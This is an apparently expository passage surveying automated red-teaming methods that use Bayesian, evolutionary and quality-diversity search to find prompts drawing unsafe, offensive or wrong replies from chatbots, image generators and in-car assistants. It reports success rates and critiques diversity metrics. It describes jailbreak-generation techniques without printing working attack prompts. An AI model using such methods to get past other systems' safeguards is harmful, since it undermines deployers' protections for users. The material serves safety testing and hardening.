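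The formula is a weighted sum, but the weight λ changes during the search. After each batch, the program raises λ by 1% if the failures are more alike than a chosen limit allows, and lowers it by about 1% if they are comfortably within the limit, so diversity is in effect a constraint. Lee and colleagues compared this rule with eight fixed weights and found that it produced about as many failures at the same diversity. With fixed weights, though, a tester would have to run a whole search to learn how much diversity each one gives.

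### Editing the pool

The second version of the search also changes up to three words of each input it picks. It uses one Gaussian process to predict the best score that editing a pool input could produce, and another to predict the score of a particular edited text. A language model proposes up to 40 replacements with the same part of speech for each word, and the program makes the best single replacement three times in a row.

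This can mean comparing 800 texts per replacement, or 2,400 per input, but the victim receives only the final text, whereas DGSlow sent its surviving rewordings to the victim to compare them. The edits don't have to preserve the meaning. "What does your husband think of it?" and "What does my spouse think of it?" are different questions, but a chatbot should answer both politely.

### What the queries bought

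The first baseline picks inputs at random from the pool. In the few-shot baseline, a language model continues a list of five inputs, selected with a preference for high scores. In the fine-tuned baseline, a language model trains on the pool inputs that caused failures and then writes new inputs. The table gives the number of failures, calculated from the published percentages and rounded to the nearest ten, with Self-BLEU in brackets.

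| Victim, pool and query budget | Random | Few-shot | Fine-tuned | Pool search | Editing search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlenderBot, Bloom's questions, 20,000 | 160 (52) | 1,480 (50) | 2,400 (59) | 2,060 (51) | 7,820 (49) |
| BlenderBot, ConvAI2, 20,000 | 220 (35) | 2,620 (43) | 3,280 (47) | 860 (34) | 8,800 (34) |
| A GPT-3.5 chatbot, hostile chats, 5,000 | 540 (40) | 1,150 (43) | 1,530 (53) | 2,020 (39) | 3,210 (41) |
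| GPT-3 continuing a text, toxicity, 10,000 | 3,410 (22) | – | – | 5,060 (20) | – |
| Stable Diffusion, 5,000 | 280 (53) | 330 (55) | 2,390 (71) | 1,380 (52) | 3,570 (52) |

BlenderBot is an open chatbot with 3 billion parameters, and Stable Diffusion is an open image generator. Lee and colleagues judged Stable Diffusion's images with its own safety filter, which compares each image with a list of sexual concepts. For GPT-3, they looked up continuations and toxicity scores in an existing dataset instead of querying the model, so they could test only the version of their method that picks from the pool.

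The editing search wins every comparison that includes it, and the budgets in the table understate how many queries the two language-model baselines used. Both needed the victim's replies to the entire pool to choose their examples, which for Bloom's questions meant a million queries on top of the 20,000. The fine-tuned model also repeats itself, especially with Stable Diffusion. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI describe the same pattern in earlier automated methods, which usually achieved diversity or effectiveness but rarely both. They handle the two separately, first generating varied goals and then training an attacker to reach them.

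The pool search finds few failures on ConvAI2 because the pool contains few. If 1.1% of random inputs cause a failure, the pool of 116,000 contains only about 1,280. The search found 860 of them, two thirds, by querying a sixth of the pool. A tester who wants thousands of failures from such a pool has to edit the inputs. However, none of the baselines edits inputs at random, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the predictions and how much from editing the inputs at all.

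A much simpler method beat the pool search on three of the five pools in the main experiment. It sorts the pool by how offensive the inputs themselves are, using the same classifier, and sends the top 20,000 to BlenderBot. When Lee and colleagues gave the predictive model that offensiveness score as an extra feature, their search matched or beat the sorted list on all five pools, though the margin was 0.3 points or less on two of them.

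With GPT-3, the list sorted by score found toxic continuations in 24.0% of cases, compared with 34.1% for random picks. Yet adding the same score as a feature raised the Bayesian search's success rate from 50.6% to 59.1%. Sorting fails if its assumption about the score is wrong, but the search's predictor can learn from results whether a higher score makes toxic continuations more or less likely.

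Using fewer queries requires more computing time on the tester's side. On ConvAI2, the pool search took 3 hours on one graphics card and the editing search took 13. The extra computing time is worthwhile when the victim is a paid service or replies slowly, but less so when it is a small open chatbot.

### Checking the judge against people

The sorted list works on chatbots partly because the judge in the dialogue experiments scores the user's input and the reply as one text, so a rude question can raise the score whatever the chatbot answers. In a stricter test, Lee and colleagues removed offensive inputs from both the pool and the texts that the methods generated. The success rate of the editing search (with the extra feature) fell from 41.2% to 15.6% on Bloom's questions and from 45.0% to 21.2% on ConvAI2. The fine-tuned model's success rate also fell, and the editing search still found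 nearly three times as many failures.

For each of three methods, they also randomly selected 500 of the conversations from ConvAI2 and had three human raters vote on whether each was offensive.

| Method | Flagged by the classifier | Flagged by people | Flagged by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few-shot | 55 | 48 | 21 |
| Fine-tuned | 89 | 48 | 25 |
| Editing search | 224 | 186 | 131 |

By the human count, the editing search finds almost four times as many failures as either baseline, so its lead is real. Lee and colleagues also use these figures to argue that their search hasn't seriously over-fitted the classifier, that is, learned to produce texts that only the classifier finds offensive. People confirmed 58% of its flagged conversations, compared with 38% and 28% for the baselines.

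That percentage is a poor test of over-fitting, because it rises automatically when a sample contains more real failures. A better test is how many of the conversations that people found harmless were still flagged by the classifier. It flagged 34 of 452 (8%) for the few-shot baseline, 64 of 452 (14%) for the fine-tuned one, and 93 of 314 (30%) for the editing search. Some of those conversations may be borderline, but the figures suggest that, as expected, a search that seeks higher classifier scores collects the classifier's mistakes along with real failures.

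### Searching among word vectors

In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) built four-token prompts from scratch instead of choosing inputs from a pool, so the prompts were not guaranteed to be readable. Each token has an embedding of 768 numbers, so a prompt is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The optimiser can move anywhere in that space, and before each query the program replaces each vector with the nearest real token. ThinkTrap later used a similar search to find prompts that produce long outputs.

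Maus and colleagues tried to make Stable Diffusion draw a chosen object. For each prompt, they generated five images and averaged the loss −log p, where p is the probability that an image classifier gives to that object. They compared two optimisers. Square Attack, borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, changes a random tenth of the numbers that encode the prompt and keeps the change if the loss falls. TuRBO is a form of Bayesian optimisation. A Gaussian process can't model the loss across a whole space of 3,072 dimensions from a few thousand results, so TuRBO searches only a box around the best point so far. The box doubles in size after a run of improvements and halves after a run of failures. When it becomes too small, the search restarts elsewhere.

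An attack succeeded if the classifier ranked the target first in most of the five images. The table shows TuRBO's success rates, with Square Attack's in brackets. Specific classes are labels such as "goldfinch", and broad ones are groups such as "bird".

| Permitted prompt | Specific classes | Broad classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any four tokens | 18.5% (1.5%) | 42.0% (12.7%) |
| No token that draws the target by itself | 58.3% (8.3%) | 60.0% (0.0%) |
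| The same, placed before a request for a different picture | 25.0% (0.0%) | 37.3% (0.0%) |

The second task is harder than the first, and its success rates are higher only because Maus and colleagues restricted it to 32 targets on which the unrestricted search had already succeeded. For broad classes in the second task, Square Attack is reported to meet this criterion 0% of the time but to meet both this and a second criterion 10% of the time, so one of those figures must be wrong. TuRBO is clearly the better optimiser. In one success, a prompt that combined a US state, a noble gas and a hotel chain produced lizards, although none of its tokens did so alone. In the third task, four tokens in front of a request for the ocean produced aircraft.

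The first row deserves more attention than the striking examples because it shows that the optimiser usually missed good, simple prompts in its search space. In that task, the search could use the target's name and try up to 5,000 prompts, or 25,000 images. Yet for 63% of the specific classes, it failed to beat both of two obvious prompts, the name alone and "a picture of a" followed by the name.

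For text, Maus and colleagues put six tokens before an ordinary request to Vicuna, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters. They again tried up to 5,000 prompts, this time to maximize the reply's perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is according to GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity often rose tenfold. Maus and colleagues call the replies nonsensical or irrelevant, and some are, including one that cites a theorem that doesn't exist. But another prompt, which asked Vicuna to correct some English sentences, made it return them in fluent German. That prompt exploited a weakness in the measure as well as one in the chatbot, because GPT-2 learned mostly from English and gives even good German a high perplexity.

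### More than one objective for image generators

Neither study requires an image prompt to look innocent. Lee and colleagues' judge records a failure whether the user openly asked for nudity and got it or made a harmless request that went wrong. The objective in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) requires the prompt to look safe and the image to be harmful. An agent rewrites the prompt each round using a judge's assessment of the image, without access to the generator's internals.

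*MineTheGap* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to find prompts whose images show social bias. A language model adds unrelated new prompts during the search, because a population bred only from its best members soon becomes too uniform. In a simple setting, the search typically converges after four rounds. *FailureAtlas* (2025) looks for the smallest set of concepts that a generator gets wrong. It searches a tree of possible concepts, skips redundant branches, and uses a learned predictor of errors to decide which branches to try first. As in Bayesian red teaming, the predictor is meant to focus compute-intensive image generation on cases where a failure is likely.

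These searches do not keep a Pareto front. Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025) compute one in *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, but they vary the generator's settings, not the prompts. Their objectives are fairness, measured by how evenly the images are spread over social groups, and how well the images match the prompt. Most of the default settings they examined were dominated, and better ones were easy to find.

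Recent work has used NSGA-II to test models that read images rather than generate them. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) alters a picture and the accompanying text so that the model no longer finds the right object. Its three objectives are the overlap between the model's answer and the correct region, the change to the picture, and the change to the text. The search runs for up to 100 generations of 50 candidates, but stops as soon as one candidate passes a fixed threshold on all three objectives. A tester who stops there gets one acceptable failure, which a constrained search could also have found, and doesn't learn how the objectives trade off against each other.

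Query budgets also tend to leave out the cost of tuning the search. *TESTNAV* (2026), which uses NSGA-II to test robustness on image, text and code benchmarks, tries 64 settings of the algorithm on four benchmarks, with two measures of fidelity each, before the final comparison. Anyone who had to retune the search for a paid victim would have to pay for these 512 combinations.

### When the predictor misleads the search

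Predictions from embeddings help only if inputs with similar embeddings get similar scores. They didn't help much in one conspicuous case from Bayesian red teaming. From a pool of 500,000 questions written by the language model OPT, the pool search found about 2,280 failures in BlenderBot, while the sorted list found 8,300. The search used most of its 20,000 queries on questions that didn't cause failures. With the offensiveness score as an extra feature, it found 10,500. The same pool and embeddings worked well without that feature against another chatbot, GODEL, so a tester couldn't have known in advance that they would work poorly on BlenderBot.

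Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested such predictors more broadly in *ProEval*. They used Gaussian processes both to estimate how often a model errs on a benchmark and to find its errors. With fixed embeddings of the questions, the estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were worse than those from random sampling on seven of nine datasets, but they were better on all nine with features built from other models' results on the same questions. Other models' errors on a question evidently predict its difficulty better than its wording does.

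The same fixed embeddings were nevertheless good at finding errors. Gemini failed on 48% of the general reasoning questions selected with them, compared with 17% of randomly selected ones. For grade-school mathematics, the rates were 30% and 7%. A search needs only a rough ranking of the candidates, so a predictor can save queries even when its estimate of the overall error rate is badly wrong.

Results from other models can mislead too. Huang and colleagues found that choosing the wrong models to learn from could raise the estimation error up to a hundredfold. Their program therefore uses only models that behave like the victim on other benchmarks, and makes no estimate when it has fewer than three such models. Testers most want these earlier results when a model is newly released, but a new model may well resemble none of its predecessors, which would make the results least useful.

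Diversity is harder to preserve, because the predictor finds failures similar to those already found. When Huang and colleagues selected questions from fixed pools, the selected questions were closer together in embedding space than random ones, with a score of about 0.7 against 1.0. They recovered most of the variety by having a language model write new questions modelled on the likely failures, and 40% of the new reasoning questions still made Gemini fail. When they also required each new question to cover a chosen topic, the rate dropped to 26%, below the 30% that the language model achieved without guidance. The unguided questions were much more alike, so neither method was better on both failure rate and variety, although *ProEval* describes its guided methods as consistently better than unguided generation.

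Lee and colleagues' diversity figures largely don't measure this problem. Their predictor compares inputs by meaning, whereas Self-BLEU compares them by wording. The search can therefore keep returning to one sensitive subject, phrase the question differently each time, and still satisfy the diversity limit. Self-BLEU also covers only the inputs, so 8,000 differently worded questions might all draw the same offensive remark. A tester has to sort the replies to find out how many kinds of failure a search has uncovered.

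## Collecting failures of many kinds with an archive

Sorting failures by kind after a search doesn't help if the search found only one kind. A genetic algorithm that looks for the single most severe failure breeds from its best candidates, and the offspring resemble their parents. If one early question about ticket prices scores higher than everything else, rewordings of it soon fill the population. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) note that higher mutation rates and rewards for novelty help, but such searches still tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions.

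To fix this, they reserved a separate place for each kind of solution, so that a new candidate competes only with others of its kind. Methods that look for solutions that are both good and different from each other are called quality-diversity search. MAP-Elites, by Mouret and Clune, is one of the simplest.

### One place for each kind

The user first chooses a few features in which solutions should differ and divides each feature into categories or intervals. Every combination of categories is a cell in a grid.

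1. Create some random candidates, score them, and put each in the cell that matches its features.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a changed copy of the candidate in it.
3. Measure the copy's score and features.
4. If the matching cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score, put the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the victim is the museum's chatbot and the tester chooses two topics and two kinds of spelling, which gives a grid of four cells. A judge grades the severity of each failure from 1 to 10. The table also lists a fluency score for each input, which the grid does not use.

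| Input | Changed copy of | Topic | Spelling | Severity | Fluency | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | tickets | correct | 7 | 0.9 | fills an empty cell |
| 2 | – | opening hours | correct | 3 | 0.8 | fills an empty cell |
| 3 | 1 | tickets | correct | 8 | 0.8 | replaces input 1 |
| 4 | 3 | tickets | faulty | 6 | 0.4 | fills an empty cell |
| 5 | 4 | opening hours | faulty | 5 | 0.4 | fills an empty cell |
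| 6 | 5 | opening hours | correct | 4 | 0.9 | replaces input 2 |
| 7 | 3 | tickets | correct | 7 | 0.7 | discarded |

The grid ends up with inputs 3, 4, 5 and 6. Its coverage, the share of cells that hold an input, is 100%, and its QD score, the sum of the grades, is 23. A search that kept only the four highest-graded inputs would end up with inputs 3, 1, 7 and 4, all about tickets.

A Pareto front of severity and fluency would hold only inputs 1 and 3. One is a rewording of the other, and together they offer a choice between a little more severity and a little more fluency. The grid throws input 1 away, although it is the more fluent of the two, and keeps both failures about opening hours, which the front drops because input 1 dominates them. A front preserves different trade-offs, and a grid preserves different behaviours. (NSGA-II can also seek variety if one of its objectives is distance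 from an archive.)

Input 6 descends from input 1 through two questions about tickets and a misspelt question about opening hours. Mouret and Clune expected such indirect paths to help, because a good candidate for one cell may be easiest to reach from a candidate in another. They cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together gave better results in each cell than searching them separately.

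Cells can also stay empty, either because no suitable input exists or because the search failed to find it.

Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argued that the best candidates of different cells probably lie close together in the search space, because high-performing solutions have much in common. For prompts, this means that even a full grid can lack variety, because one trick may produce the best prompts in many cells.

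### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to find prompts that make language models give unsafe replies. Its grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, on one side and ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings, on the other. Each round of the search has five steps.

1. Pick a stored prompt at random as the parent, and pick a cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts do badly.
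2. Have a language model rewrite the parent twice, once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new style.
3. Discard the result if its BLEU overlap with the parent is too high. This removes about a quarter of the rewrites.
4. Send the prompt to the victim. A judge, also a language model, compares the reply with the reply to the prompt now in the target cell and decides which is less safe.
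5. Keep the winner in the cell.

The judge compares each pair of replies several times, with their order swapped, and the majority verdict decides. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to grades because language models agree with people more often when comparing replies than when grading them. Also, once a prompt has the highest possible grade, no later prompt can replace it.

Standard MAP-Elites chooses a candidate's cell by measuring its features, but Rainbow Teaming stores each prompt in the cell for which the program wrote it. This avoids errors from an unreliable classifier, but a prompt stored under the attack style "role play" may contain no role play. Samvelyan and colleagues evaluated the finished grids with GPT-4 and with Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Llama Guard checks whether the reply violates the assigned risk category, but neither evaluator checks the attack style.

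After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% of those for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, drew replies that GPT-4 rated as unsafe. These percentages cover only the prompts that survived the search, so they don't measure the share of attempts that succeeded. GPT-4 seems an acceptable judge here, since its ratings matched people's on 81% of a sample of 100 replies, and people agreed with each other on 83%.

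Rainbow Teaming could also choose what to ask within each category, so the 92% means only that almost every cell has some request that the victim handles badly. It did much worse when it had to elicit 100 specific harmful behaviours from a benchmark called JailbreakBench. With ten prompts for each behaviour and four replies to each prompt, it succeeded on 41 behaviours according to Llama Guard and on 7 according to the benchmark's own classifier. PAIR, an attack that refines prompts for one request at a time, succeeded on 11 and 1 with the same language model writing the prompts.

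On average, prompts worked about half as well on other models as on the model they were found on. Prompts found on Llama 3 succeeded 82% of the time on Mistral and 66% on GPT-4o. Those found on Mistral succeeded only 10% of the time on Llama 3 and 1% on Llama 2, so testers who practise on an easy model will learn little about a harder one.

Vassiliades and Mouret's concern about similar winners was justified. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the overlap check in step 3, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused its most effective prompts across cells. The overlap check, rather than the grid, kept the wording varied. But the check compares a prompt only with its parent, so two offspring of the same parent can still be nearly identical.

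The choice of axes also affects how varied the collected failures are. In a cybersecurity test, the grid had ten types of attack and ten intervals of prompt length, so ten prompts of different lengths could fill ten cells even if they all exposed the same fault. An automatic evaluator counted every stored prompt as a success on all four victims, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%.

### Training the victim on what the search found

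Varied failures can serve as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B and collected 1,500 prompts. They fine-tuned the model to refuse 1,200 of them and held out the other 300 for testing.

On those 300 prompts, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, or one prompt. PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 14% to zero. The model lost less than one percentage point on tests of school mathematics and general knowledge, and its average helpfulness score barely changed.

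Samvelyan and colleagues then ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, and this time 39% of the stored prompts succeeded. The 300 test prompts had come from the same search as the training prompts, run against the model before fine-tuning, so testing on them mainly showed that the refusals carry over to similar prompts. The new search could find weaknesses that the training had missed. Reporting only the first test would have understated the remaining success rate by a factor of more than 100.

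Still, a fall from 92% to 39% is a real improvement, and it came from 1,200 examples that nobody had to write by hand. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of searching and training to lower the figure again, but did not run them.

### More failures or more storage?

In *RainbowPlus*, Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) removed the limit of one prompt per cell. In each round, their program writes 20 candidates for a cell, and a judge estimates the probability that each reply is unsafe. The program stores every candidate whose estimated probability is above 0.6 and never deletes any. After 1,000 rounds against Ministral 8B, it had stored 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

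The baseline's figure of 100 is the size of its grid. The appendix lists ten risk categories and ten attack styles, and the baseline stores one prompt for each combination. It therefore has exactly 100 prompts for each of the four victims, including Gemma 2, on which only 3% to 14% of them worked. The count includes prompts that failed, and it could not exceed 100 however well the baseline searched.

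Storage explains only part of the gap. The baseline writes one candidate per round, so it could have collected only about 1,000 in 1,000 rounds even if it had kept everything. The remaining tenfold difference could come from RainbowPlus writing up to 20 times as many candidates. The hundredfold ratio is therefore little evidence that RainbowPlus searches better.

Dang and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by reducing their collection to one prompt per cell. The table shows success rates on Ministral when both searches started from the same dataset of harmful questions.

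| Prompts counted | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Rainbow Teaming, one per cell | 54.4% |
| RainbowPlus, everything stored | 87.4% |
| RainbowPlus, the median prompt in each cell | 91.7% |
| RainbowPlus, the highest-scoring prompt in each cell | 95.6% |

The paper's abstract puts the 95.6% next to the 10,418 prompts, although that figure applies to a selection of at most 100. The selection also favours prompts that the judge misgrades, because a small version of Llama Guard chose them and a larger version graded them. The median prompts depend less on lucky scores and still do far better than the baseline, so RainbowPlus fills the grid with more effective prompts, though it uses many more candidates.

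It is unknown whether the other ten thousand prompts add any variety. Dang and colleagues measured diversity only on the version with one prompt per cell, because comparing all the prompts with each other would take too much computation. On that version, both methods had a diversity score (1 minus Self-BLEU) of 0.84 on Ministral.

The other main result for RainbowPlus comes from a test on 400 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench set. It succeeded on 81.1% of them on average over 12 models, against 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of nine other attacks. Almost all of this lead comes from Llama 2, on which RainbowPlus reached 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo 36.3%. Without that model, the averages are 81.3% and 80.9%. RainbowPlus also did much better on the ten small open models, where it averaged 93.8%, than on the two closed ones, GPT-4o Mini (29.0%) and GPT-4.1 Nano (6.0%).

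HarmBench doesn't test the archive's main purpose, which is to collect failures of many kinds. It counts each request once, however many prompts succeed on it, so finding a second kind of failure on the same request doesn't raise a method's score.

### Trading success against variety and realism

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, January 2026) gives a language model a description of one forbidden category and has it write thousands of prompts in parallel, without a grid of attack styles. The 14 categories come from Llama Guard's policy and range from violent crime to election misinformation. The victim answers each prompt five times, and the prompt counts as successful only if all five replies are unsafe.

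Requiring all five replies to be unsafe is a strict rule. The JailbreakBench and transfer tests in Rainbow Teaming required only one unsafe reply out of four. A prompt that draws an unsafe reply half the time would pass the four-reply test 94% of the time and the five-reply test only 3% of the time.

Hu and colleagues measure four things:

- success rate, averaged over the 14 categories
- coverage, the share of categories in which more than 10% of the prompts succeed, not counting near-duplicates
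- diversity, the average number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts from a category, found by grouping their embeddings into clusters
- fidelity, or closeness to what real users type

Fidelity is a ratio of perplexities, averaged over the categories:

fidelity = perplexity of real users' prompts / perplexity of generated prompts

The scoring model is a version of GPT-2 trained on real conversations with ChatGPT. A fidelity of 0.5 means the generated prompts are twice as surprising as real ones.

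Before any training, the search could make prompts more realistic only with a large drop in its success rate. Hu and colleagues mixed the attack model's word probabilities with those of a model of real users' prompts. Giving the second model a 20% share raised fidelity from 0.475 to 0.498 but cut the success rate from 21.1% to 12.6%.

They then fine-tuned the attack model with DPO on pairs of successful and unsuccessful prompts. To increase diversity, they started from 5,000 successful prompts per category and repeatedly deleted one of the two most similar prompts until 2,000 remained. To increase fidelity, they added pairs in which both prompts succeeded and the less surprising one counted as better. The table gives results against Llama 3.1 8B.

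| Attack model | Categories covered | Success rate | Topics | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not fine-tuned | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success only | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and diversity | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained for success and fidelity | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all three | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

The last row dominates the first. None of the four fine-tuned models dominates another, so a tester can choose among them by deciding, for example, whether 139 more topics and more natural prompts are worth a success rate about eight points lower. Hu and colleagues call their method Pareto-optimal, but the table can only show that none of the settings they tried dominates these.

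When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the attack model on only nine categories, its success rate also rose two- to fourfold on categories left out of training. This benefit began to shrink with more than 3,000 training examples per category.

They also ran repeated rounds, which Rainbow Teaming did not, and after each one trained the victim to refuse the prompts that had succeeded. With a fixed attack model, the success rate fell from 21.1% to 13.7% over two rounds. When they retrained the attack model on the updated victim each time, the rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, and the number of topics only from 321 to 306. Each round of training made the victim harder to attack, but the success rate fell by a smaller proportion when the attack model was also retrained.

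Jailbreak-Zero's final 39.4% is an average over everything the attack model wrote, so it is not directly comparable to Rainbow Teaming's 39% after fine-tuning, which is a share of the best prompts from each cell.

On 200 HarmBench requests, the attack model without fine-tuning succeeded on 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5. For each request, Hu and colleagues used smaller models to pick the best 30 of 1,000 prompts, sent those 30 to the victim, and counted the request as a success if any of them worked. If each of 30 prompts had an independent 10% chance of working, at least one would also work on about 96% of requests. The reported rates measure what a persistent attacker can achieve, and the chance that a single prompt works may be far lower.

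### How diversity scores can mislead

Every diversity score in these studies can go up without the search finding a new kind of failure.

| Measure | What else can raise it |
| --- | --- |
| Filled cells | near-copies stored under different labels, or a grid with finer divisions |
| Number of prompts | more storage, more candidates, or a looser check for duplicates |
| 1 minus Self-BLEU | paraphrases of a single request |
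| Number of topics | one trick applied to many subjects, or smaller clusters |

In one invented set of ten inputs to the museum's chatbot, the same confusing paragraph comes before questions on ten different topics. In another, ten differently worded questions all ask for a refund. The first set scores well on topic variety and badly on Self-BLEU, and the second does the reverse. Yet the first may expose only an inability to cope with the paragraph, and the second only a mistake about refunds. Using both measures would catch these two sets, but would miss a search that applied one trick to many topics and also varied its wording.

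Diversity scores also depend on the size of the set. Self-BLEU tends to rise as a set grows, because each text has more others to match, so it should be compared only between sets of equal size. Jailbreak-Zero's topic count can instead favor larger sets. If a category has fewer than 1,000 successful prompts, Hu and colleagues count topics among those it has, so a higher success rate can raise the diversity score by itself. That may explain part of the rise from 196 to 321 topics, though training for success alone lowered the count.

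Scores with the same name are not comparable across papers. Samvelyan and colleagues report a Self-BLEU of 0.42 for Rainbow Teaming. Figures from Dang and colleagues, who used different models and a version of Self-BLEU that counts only single words, imply about 0.16 for the same method.

Letting groups form during the search avoids choosing a grid in advance, but the result depends on how similarity is defined. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, compared two definitions of similarity between prompts. One uses the cosine between their embeddings, and the other uses a language model to check whether they imply each other. They also compared two ways of forming groups, which they call species. In the first, every member must be close to the group's best prompt. In the second, groups grow through chains of neighbours, so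 two quite different prompts can end up in the same group if both are close to a third.

On a collection of 3,139 prompts, embeddings mostly produced single-topic groups, while implication combined with chains produced a few large groups that mixed topics. Shelar and Desell then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run. The most successful prompts became more alike in every combination, and keeping more species did not reliably keep them more varied.

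Some newer searches use the victim's behaviour as well as the prompts. Dong and colleagues describe T-MAP, a version of MAP-Elites for AI agents. It evaluates each prompt by the sequence of actions the agent takes with its tools.

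## Testing in-car assistants with evolutionary search

If a driver asks for an Italian restaurant and the car's assistant suggests a Chinese one, the assistant has failed, even if its reply is short, polite and harmless. Most of the searches described so far would ignore this mistake, because they look for offensive or overlong text. STELLAR, a testing program from January 2026, looks for wrong answers as well as unsafe ones. It comes from BMW, the Technical University of Munich and the Munich research institute fortiss. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, tried it on three applications:

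- SafeQA, in which language models on their own receive unsafe requests
- NaviQA-I, an open-source in-car assistant that recommends places from a fixed Yelp dataset
- NaviQA-II, BMW's own assistant, which looks places up online and also answers questions about the car

STELLAR can access only the responses of the systems it tests. The two navigation assistants return a structured record of each recommended place along with their spoken reply, so a program can check the recommendation without interpreting text.

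NSGA-II searches over lists of features, such as "bar", "polite" and "rated 4", rather than editing sentences. A language model turns each list into something a driver might say.

### From a fixed checklist to a search

The idea of describing prompts by features came from an earlier tool, *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025). It aims to generate a balanced set of unsafe prompts, because existing collections were unbalanced and out of date. In one, only one of 839 drug-related entries mentioned fentanyl. ASTRAL combines 14 safety categories, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques, for 420 combinations. For each combination, one language model writes prompts using stored examples and current news, and another judges the replies. ASTRAL exposed nearly twice as many unsafe replies as a fixed dataset with the same number of prompts. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's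 o3-mini* (2025) describes its use on that model before release.

ASTRAL's tests are all fixed in advance, so it doesn't add more slang if slang turns out to confuse a model. The number of combinations also multiplies with every new feature. Sorokin and colleagues calculate that eight features with five values each would give over 390,000 combinations and take more than 20 days at five seconds per test. STELLAR keeps the features but uses the results of earlier tests to choose which combinations to try next.

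### An utterance as a list of features

For navigation, STELLAR uses 13 features in three groups. Content features describe the kind of place the driver wants and its cuisine, price, rating, payment method and parking. Style features cover politeness, slang, how indirect the request is, and whether it sounds like a command or a conversation. Perturbations imitate hesitant speech and speech recognition errors by deleting words, inserting fillers such as "uh", or replacing a word with one that sounds the same, such as "eye" for "I".

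The paper reports 11,664,000 possible combinations for navigation and 5,600 for SafeQA, which has eight features. The feature lists published with the later STELLAR-D study instead give 6,350,400 combinations for 11 navigation features and 90,720 for eight safety features. By either count, a navigation run of about 1,000 tests covers a tiny fraction of the combinations.

The search works with numbers, so it encodes each feature as one. Values with a natural order become fractions. For example, if the possible ratings are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, the rating 4 is second in the list and becomes 1/4. Values without an order, such as "bar" and "museum", get an index. Constraints then remove combinations that make no sense, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop.

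Finally, the language model GPT-4o-mini writes the request. It receives the features, ten example requests, and instructions to sound human and use no more than 12 words. Two experts checked 50 of its requests and judged 93.5% of them valid on average.

### One restaurant request

For example, from an unperturbed list of features that includes "restaurant", "Italian" and "rating 4", the generator might produce "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4." The assistant could then reply that it has found the Golden Lantern nearby and offer directions, even though the record for the Golden Lantern describes a Chinese restaurant rated 3.5.

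Two fitness functions score the answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and the search tries to lower both. The content score compares the recommended place with the request:

f₂ = Σ wᵢ(1 − dᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distance between the requested and actual values of attribute i, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight, which is 2 for the kind of place and 1 for everything else. The Golden Lantern gets 2 points for being a restaurant, 0.75 for a rating one step too low, and 0 for cuisine if the comparison requires an exact match. Its content score is therefore 2.75/4, or about 0.69. If the assistant recommends several places, only the best match counts. If no suitable place exists and the assistant returns none, it scores 1.

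The response score concerns the wording of the reply. A judge, again GPT-4o-mini, grades how well the reply addresses the request (R), how direct it is (D), and whether it offers a next step (P). Each grade is 0, 0.5 or 1, and

f₁ = 0.55R + 0.30D + 0.15P

The response scores 0.725 if the judge notices the wrong cuisine and gives half marks for R, and 1 if the judge misses the error.

STELLAR counts a test as a failure if either score is below 0.75, so the Golden Lantern fails regardless of the judge's score. But a Chinese restaurant with the requested rating of 4 would have a content score of exactly 3/4 and pass that check. The test would then fail only if the judge's score were below 0.75, even though Sorokin and colleagues use this mix-up as an example of a failure.

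The failed request has low scores, so it is likely to become a parent. Suppose its partner asks for a German bar rated 5. If crossover swaps their cuisines, the children ask for a German restaurant rated 4 and an Italian bar rated 5. Mutation then changes each feature with a probability of 0.07. With 13 features, that averages slightly less than one change per child, and about 39% of children don't change. For ordered features, crossover and mutation favour values close to the parents' values. Unordered features, such as the type of venue, have no closer or further values, so crossover swaps them and mutation replaces them.

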